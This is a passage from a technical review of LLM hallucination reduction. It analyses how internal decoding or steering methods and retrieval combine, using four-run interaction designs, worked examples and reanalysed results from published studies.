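| Invented reference | The trial does not exist | Retrieval before writing, or a database lookup |
| Wrong metadata | The trial exists, but two of the listed authors had no part in it | Copying the database record |
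| No support | The trial tested the drug on tension headaches | Comparing the sentence with the paper |
| Wrong number | The trial reports 24% | Comparing the number with the results |
| Overstated finding | The trial reports 42%, but in 30 patients with no control group | Examining the study's methods |

Steering toward refusal could prevent the invented reference, much as Claude Opus 4.8 avoids many fabrications by declining to answer, but it can't find a real trial to cite instead. Retrieval can find one, and it also prevents most inventions if the system allows citations only to retrieved papers. For references that authors add by other means, looking each one up catches most fabrications, although a person still needs to check for false alarms.

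Internal methods are slightly more promising for metadata. Many of the references in Naser's study were close to a real record, which suggests that the models had stored part of it. Changing the word scores might recover a little more, but it might also make some references worse. Zhao and colleagues found that when hallucinated references named real researchers, those researchers had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. If a model's late layers add a famous name because it is common in the field, layer contrast would favor that name, just as it could favor Sydney over Canberra. Copying the record avoids this risk and worked well in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

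The tension headache trial would pass both of those checks, because it exists and the reference describes it correctly. Only comparing the sentence with the paper can reveal the mismatch. Internal methods such as context-aware decoding and steering toward the passage could help here, because they aim to keep the model close to the retrieved text as it writes. Neither would help if the system had retrieved the wrong trial, and a method that strengthens the model's memory could make the error more likely. OpenScholar would be a good system on which to test internal methods combined with retrieval and citation checking, because its citation scores leave plenty of room for improvement on this error.

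A wrong number is harder to notice, because 42% and 24% are equally plausible. Wu and colleagues found that models often accept small alterations to a figure in a document, so a model's own probabilities do little to catch such errors. An internal signal, such as the feature that Xiong and colleagues found for unsupported numbers, could still flag the figure for checking. Correcting the figure to 24% requires the trial's results. A text-based checker may not have them if the figure appears only in a chart, or if the system can read only the abstract, as happens in OpenScholar with papers that are not open access.

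The overstated finding is the hardest of the five errors for these methods to correct. Steering might make the model write more cautiously, but the right amount of caution depends on facts about the trial, namely the number of patients and the missing control group. A claim check can correct the sentence if the paper is cautious. If the paper also says that the drug prevents migraine, the check will pass the sentence because it agrees with its source. VERIRAG also examines each study's methods, but the evidence that it works is limited. For now, catching this error probably requires a reader who knows how to judge a trial.

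## Whether the two kinds of correction add up

Suppose steering alone raises a model's accuracy by 3 points and retrieval alone raises it by 26. Using both could raise it by 29 points, by 26, or by less than retrieval does alone. The separate results don't show whether the two methods correct the same answers, or whether one introduces errors into answers that the other leaves unchanged.

### Four runs on the same questions

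A proper test runs one model on the same questions four times: with neither method, with the internal method only, with the external method only, and with both. If A is the accuracy in each run, then

interaction = A(both) − A(internal) − A(external) + A(neither)

This is the internal method's gain with retrieval on, minus its gain with retrieval off. If each method helps on its own, the pair can be:

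- additive: the interaction is zero, so the joint gain is the sum of the separate gains
- mutually reinforcing: the interaction is positive, so the joint gain is larger than the sum
- redundant: the interaction is negative, but using both is at least as good as using the better one alone
- interfering: the interaction is negative, and using both is worse than using the better one alone

Even unrelated methods will usually look somewhat redundant, because a wrong answer can only be corrected once. If neither method breaks any right answers, and each corrects errors independently of the other, then

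error(both) = error(internal) × error(external) / error(neither)

Suppose the error rate is 40% with neither method, 30% with the internal one alone and 20% with the external one alone. The formula predicts 15% with both, while adding the two gains gives 10%. The interaction is therefore −5 points, even though the methods don't conflict.

Real methods also break right answers. If a method has repair rate r and harm rate h, and the model's accuracy without it is A, then

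net gain = r · (1 − A) − h · A

As A rises, the method has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to break. Above A = r/(r + h), it breaks more answers than it repairs. It can therefore help a model that answers from memory and hurt the same model once it has documents, even if r and h stay the same.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right from memory.

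| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 30 |
| Retrieval alone | 280 of 400 (70%) | 15 of 600 (2.5%) | 265 |

Suppose that steering and retrieval share 40 repairs but break different answers, and that every repair and breakage still happens when they run together. Together they repair 50 + 280 − 40 = 290 answers and break 20 + 15 = 35, for a joint gain of 255. The separate gains add up to 295, so the interaction is −40. Retrieval alone gained 265, so adding steering loses 10 answers, because only 10 of steering's 50 repairs are new and it still breaks 20 answers.

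The result depends on how many repairs the methods share.

| Shared repairs | Joint gain | Interaction | What steering adds to retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 295 | 0 | +30 |
| 20 | 275 | −20 | +10 |
| 30 | 265 | −30 | 0 |
| 40 | 255 | −40 | −10 |
| 50 | 245 | −50 | −20 |

An overlap of 40 is only slightly higher than chance would produce. Retrieval repairs 70% of all wrong answers, so by chance alone it would repair 35 of the 50 that steering repairs. The net-gain formula gives a similar result. Retrieval leaves 135 wrong answers and 865 right ones, and at its usual rates steering would repair about 17 and break about 29, a loss of 12. Steering stops helping when accuracy passes 79%, and retrieval has already raised it to 86.5%. The error formula ignores breakages, so it predicts a gain of 10 answers from steering instead of a loss.

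The combination would do better if the retrieved passages preserved 15 of the 20 correct answers that steering breaks. Steering would then add 5 correct answers despite the 40 shared repairs. A positive interaction would require more, such as the steered model correctly using passages that the unsteered model misinterprets. If 60 questions were answered correctly only with both methods, the joint gain would be 315 and the interaction +20.

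Retrieval can also turn far more right answers wrong than in this example. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) tested eight models on a fact-checking dataset designed to include misleading documents, and all eight were less accurate with one retrieved document than with none. When o4-mini received only misleading documents, its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 33.4%, so the documents must have turned at least 48% of its right answers wrong. An internal method that helps a model resist such documents would have many more errors to prevent.

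### The nearest real data

Gema and colleagues tested several internal methods on Natural Questions and MuSiQue, both closed-book and open-book, which provides all four runs. The open-book prompts include passages that support the answer, so the results don't cover cases where retrieval fails to find them.

Their own method, DeCoRe, contrasts a model with a damaged version of itself, in which the attention heads that copy from the prompt are switched off. To find these heads, they hid an answer in a long unrelated text and measured how much of the answer each head copied. Switching off the ten strongest heads in Llama 3 8B lowered its agreement with altered passages from 60.6% to 42.9%, but barely changed its closed-book accuracy (29.0% to 28.8%). DeCoRe uses the same formula as context-aware decoding, with the intact model's prediction as p₊ and the damaged model's as p₋. In the main variant,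 the strength α is the entropy of the intact model's prediction, so the contrast is stronger when the model is less certain. The damaged model mainly loses access to the passage, so DeCoRe should help more when there is a passage.

The table shows how many points each method added to accuracy, with the interaction calculated from the published scores. For MuSiQue, the models wrote out their reasoning.

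| Model | Method | Natural Questions: no passage | With passage | Interaction | MuSiQue: no passage | With passage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Inference-Time Intervention | −7.0 | −13.5 | −6.5 | −10.4 | −31.5 | −21.1 |
| | DoLa | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| | DeCoRe | −0.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.7 | +4.6 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Inference-Time Intervention | −1.5 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
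| | DoLa | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| | DeCoRe | +0.4 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | DoLa | −2.1 | −0.5 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +4.5 |
| | DeCoRe | −0.9 | +1.8 | +2.6 | 0.0 | +7.4 | +7.4 |

The largest negative interactions come from Inference-Time Intervention on the 8B model, but they are not good evidence that steering conflicts with the passage. Steering made this model's answers worse in general, and it lowered the score by more points with a passage because the model had more than twice as many right answers to lose as it did without one.

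On the 70B model, the same method lowered accuracy slightly without a passage and raised it slightly with one. The two kinds of correction seem to reinforce each other here, but their interaction has the opposite sign on MuSiQue. The percentages for Natural Questions are consistent with a set of 2,655 questions, and an interaction of one or two percentage points could arise by chance in a set that size.

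DeCoRe's interactions are mostly positive, as its design would suggest. It mainly helps the models use the passage and adds little to what they recall.

A developer can't decide whether to combine two methods from the interaction alone. On Natural Questions, for example, DoLa made Qwen2 less accurate both with and without a passage, and the interaction was positive only because accuracy fell less with the passage. The decision depends on how both methods together compare with retrieval alone.

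Without a passage, the two predictions that context-aware decoding compares are identical, so it becomes ordinary decoding. Its interaction with retrieval is therefore its effect when a passage is present. On Natural Questions with correct passages, that effect was 0.2 points for the 8B model and 0.8 for the 70B model. When the passages were altered and answers that agreed with them were counted as correct, the effect was 13.6 points for the 8B model and 8.6 for the 70B model.

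On Natural Questions, the runs also differed in their prompts, as well as in the passage. The closed-book prompt had eight worked examples, while the open-book prompt had one and told the model to use only the search results. The interaction therefore includes any effect of the prompt on the internal method. MuSiQue is a cleaner comparison because both prompts had 17 examples.

DeCoRe also had an advantage, because its main score on each task matches the best result from ten settings for the number of heads to switch off. For the 70B model on Natural Questions, the best number was 80 with a passage and 70 or 100 without one. The choice mattered little in this case, since using 80 in both runs changes the interaction only from 1.2 to 1.4 points.

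### Studies with a run missing

Other studies come close to this comparison, but each lacks at least one of the four runs. The CTRLA ablation has no run with steering but without search, Bi and colleagues used false edits instead of correct passages, and the SPACE experiments measured factuality and faithfulness on different questions.

*An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa with two forms of retrieval but not without retrieval. In one, the model received a single paragraph found by searching for the question. In the other, called ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and searching. The scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the accepted answer, on 500 questions per dataset.

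| Model | Retrieval | HotpotQA: ordinary | DoLa | 2WikiMultihopQA: ordinary | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | None | 20.3 | – | 28.4 | – |
| | One paragraph | 27.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 12.6 |
| | ReAct | 19.5 | 32.6 | 43.1 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 28.9 | – | 33.5 | – |
| | One paragraph | 39.5 | 39.9 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| | ReAct | 34.7 | 35.7 | 54.6 | 55.1 |

How much DoLa and retrieval reinforce each other depends heavily on the form of retrieval. The paper's abstract highlights the rise from 19.5 to 32.6, but with a single paragraph, DoLa lowered the same model's score on the same questions by 6.8 points.

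Much of the gain with ReAct may also come from finishing more attempts rather than getting more facts right. With ordinary decoding, Qwen2 finished only 47.9% of its HotpotQA attempts in the required format. Context-aware decoding raised this to 74.5% and the score to 28.5. If unfinished attempts score zero, the average for finished ones fell from about 41 to 38, so finishing more often accounts for all of that method's gain. DoLa scored higher than context-aware decoding while finishing fewer attempts, so finishing more often probably doesn't explain all of its gain.

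*Grounded Decoding* (2026) is unusual in also measuring citations. Retrieval with DoLa scored slightly higher than standard retrieval on FActScore (73.2 against 71.2) and citations (48.5 against 47.5), but the citation difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 1.1 points. A decoder designed to use retrieved passages reached 84.5 on FActScore and 58.6 on citations. These figures show what DoLa adds to retrieval, but testing whether the effects of the two add up would also require running the model without retrieval, both with and without DoLa.

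The interaction also depends on the kind of document. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steering models toward faithfulness largely preserved their accuracy when there was no passage and helped them adopt updated information from one, but it also made them easier to mislead. The interaction is therefore positive for some documents and negative for others, so the average across a mix of them could be close to zero.

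An internal method can also duplicate what the prompt already does. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) steered models on 80 retrieval examples that required them either to decline or to handle a conflict. The gains were smaller for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Granite models, probably because the prompt already produced much of the desired behavior. Li and colleagues similarly found that steering LLaMA-7B added little once the prompt included example questions.

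### A better design, tested on retrieval

A recent study of retrieval systems is a good model for this kind of experiment, although it includes no internal method. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested four features in all 16 combinations, using 24 questions about long public documents and two models. The features were:

- adding neighboring passages from the same section
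- splitting the question into smaller searches
- using a document's table of contents to load whole pages
- checking the finished answer

Claude Opus 4.6 scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer.

The last feature, which the paper calls verification, checks whether the answer is complete. A small model splits the question into points and marks whether the answer covers each one. If any are missing, the system searches again and rewrites the answer. This step does not look for false claims to remove, though accuracy improved by 0.25 points on the five-point scale.

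The check and the table of contents had the largest separate effects. Their average scores across the other features were:

| | No completeness check | Completeness check |
|---|---|---|
| No table of contents | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| Table of contents | 4.00 | 4.27 |

The separate gains add up to 0.81, but the joint gain is 0.57, so the interaction is −0.24. (Chong reports −0.12, using a convention that halves it.) The features may fill some of the same gaps. In three of four comparisons, the check triggered fewer rewrites when the table of contents was on.

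Chong does not call this overlap established. Of the 11 interactions in the design, only this one had a 95% interval that excluded zero. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be about 43%. The interaction also shrank by about 40% when two other models graded the answers, and its intervals then included zero. Detecting an interaction generally takes about four times as much data as detecting a main effect of the same size, and the study used only 24 questions.

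The design could test steering, retrieval and a citation check in eight combinations. It should also cover several kinds of question. Splitting the question, for example, helped with some kinds but appeared to hurt with those it was meant to help most. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), another study that crosses retrieval features, found that the strongest interactions depend on the metric. In one of its tests, additional checks changed how faithful the answers were but not how well the system ranked documents.

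### Refusals scored as errors or successes

Scoring refusals inconsistently can make corrections appear to interact when they don't. *Beyond Component Strength* (Krishnan, 2025) tested a retrieval system with three additions: a web search, a second model to verify claims, and a confidence threshold that varies with the question. The first four rows of the table use 25 ordinary and borderline questions.

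| System | Recorded as hallucinating | Recorded as declining |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 40% |
| Web search only | 0% | 40% |
| Second verifier only | 40% | 0% |
| Variable threshold only | 0% | 40% |
| All three | 40% | 2% |

On ten borderline questions, the baseline and the system with the second verifier both replied that they didn't have enough information. The baseline labeled these replies "abstained", but the other system labeled them "unsupported", which counted as hallucination. This made the second verifier seem to cause hallucinations on 40% of questions. Krishnan found the error by reading the answers.

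Krishnan still concludes that the three additions reinforce each other, because together they cut refusals from 40% to 2%. The same labeling problem may explain much of this drop too. The full system includes the second verifier, which on its own reduced recorded refusals to zero without changing the replies. Krishnan also reports that the full system refused 34% of adversarial questions, which can't be consistent with a 2% refusal rate unless most refusals had another label. The last row covers 50 questions, including 25 adversarial ones, so it isn't comparable with the others. Even if the effect were real, the study couldn't show which pair was responsible, because no run combined just two additions.

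Refusals can also inflate a score. Chuang and colleagues note that "I have no comment" should earn nothing for informativeness on TruthfulQA, but the automatic judge in Gema and colleagues' tests seems to have rated about 60% of the 70B model's refusals as informative. In the last column below, refusals earn no credit but still count in the denominator.

| Model | Method | Published true-and-informative score | Excluding refusals |
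|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 44.6% | 33.7% |
| | Inference-Time Intervention | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 66.5% | 34.9% |
| | Inference-Time Intervention | 56.9% | 43.9% |
| | Contrastive decoding | 76.4% | 35.0% |

On the 70B model, excluding refusals turns steering's 10-point loss into a 9-point gain and eliminates contrastive decoding's 10-point gain. Refusals would also distort any interaction calculated from the published scores. Recording right, wrong and declined answers separately in all four runs would avoid this.

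### Strength and computing time

Developers usually choose the strength of an internal method using prompts without documents, and the best strength may change once documents are added. Gema and colleagues tried several fixed values of α in DeCoRe on Llama 3 8B.

| Strength α | TruthfulQA, weight on true answers | Natural Questions, no passage | Natural Questions, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
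| 0 (ordinary decoding) | 55.7% | 29.0% | 69.7% |
| 0.5 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 70.6% |
| 1 | 55.9% | 28.9% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 28.1% | 62.9% |
| 8 | 58.4% | 23.5% | 43.2% |

A developer who tuned α on TruthfulQA would choose 8, which lowers the score by more than 26 points when the model is given a passage. Tuning on closed-book questions would be safer, but a strength of 4 looks nearly harmless on those questions and still lowers the score by almost 7 points with a passage. The interaction therefore depends on the steering strength.

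*How Context Shapes Truth* offers one reason the right strength for truthfulness steering might change when documents are added. Adding context changes both the size and direction of the model's internal truth signal, and in smaller models the change in size matters more. A steering strength that suits a closed-book prompt may then be too high or too low for a prompt with documents. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests steering at one fixed strength across different conditions and finds that it does not always control the model reliably. A four-run test could also keep the strength fixed, or tune each run separately on questions kept out of the final test. Tuning only the combined run would favor the combination.

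Extra computing time can also make a combination look better than it is. In Chong's study, systems with the completeness check averaged 210 seconds per answer, compared with 92 seconds without it. Part of the check's benefit may come from searching and writing again. Huang recommends giving methods the same number of tokens or amount of time when one of them can revisit its mistakes. If a steered system also searches more often, a fair comparison would allow the unsteered system as many searches.

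Huang also recommends scoring the search separately from the answer. As with CTRLA, giving the steered and unsteered models identical passages would isolate how well each model uses them. A second test in which each model runs its own searches would measure the effect on the whole system.
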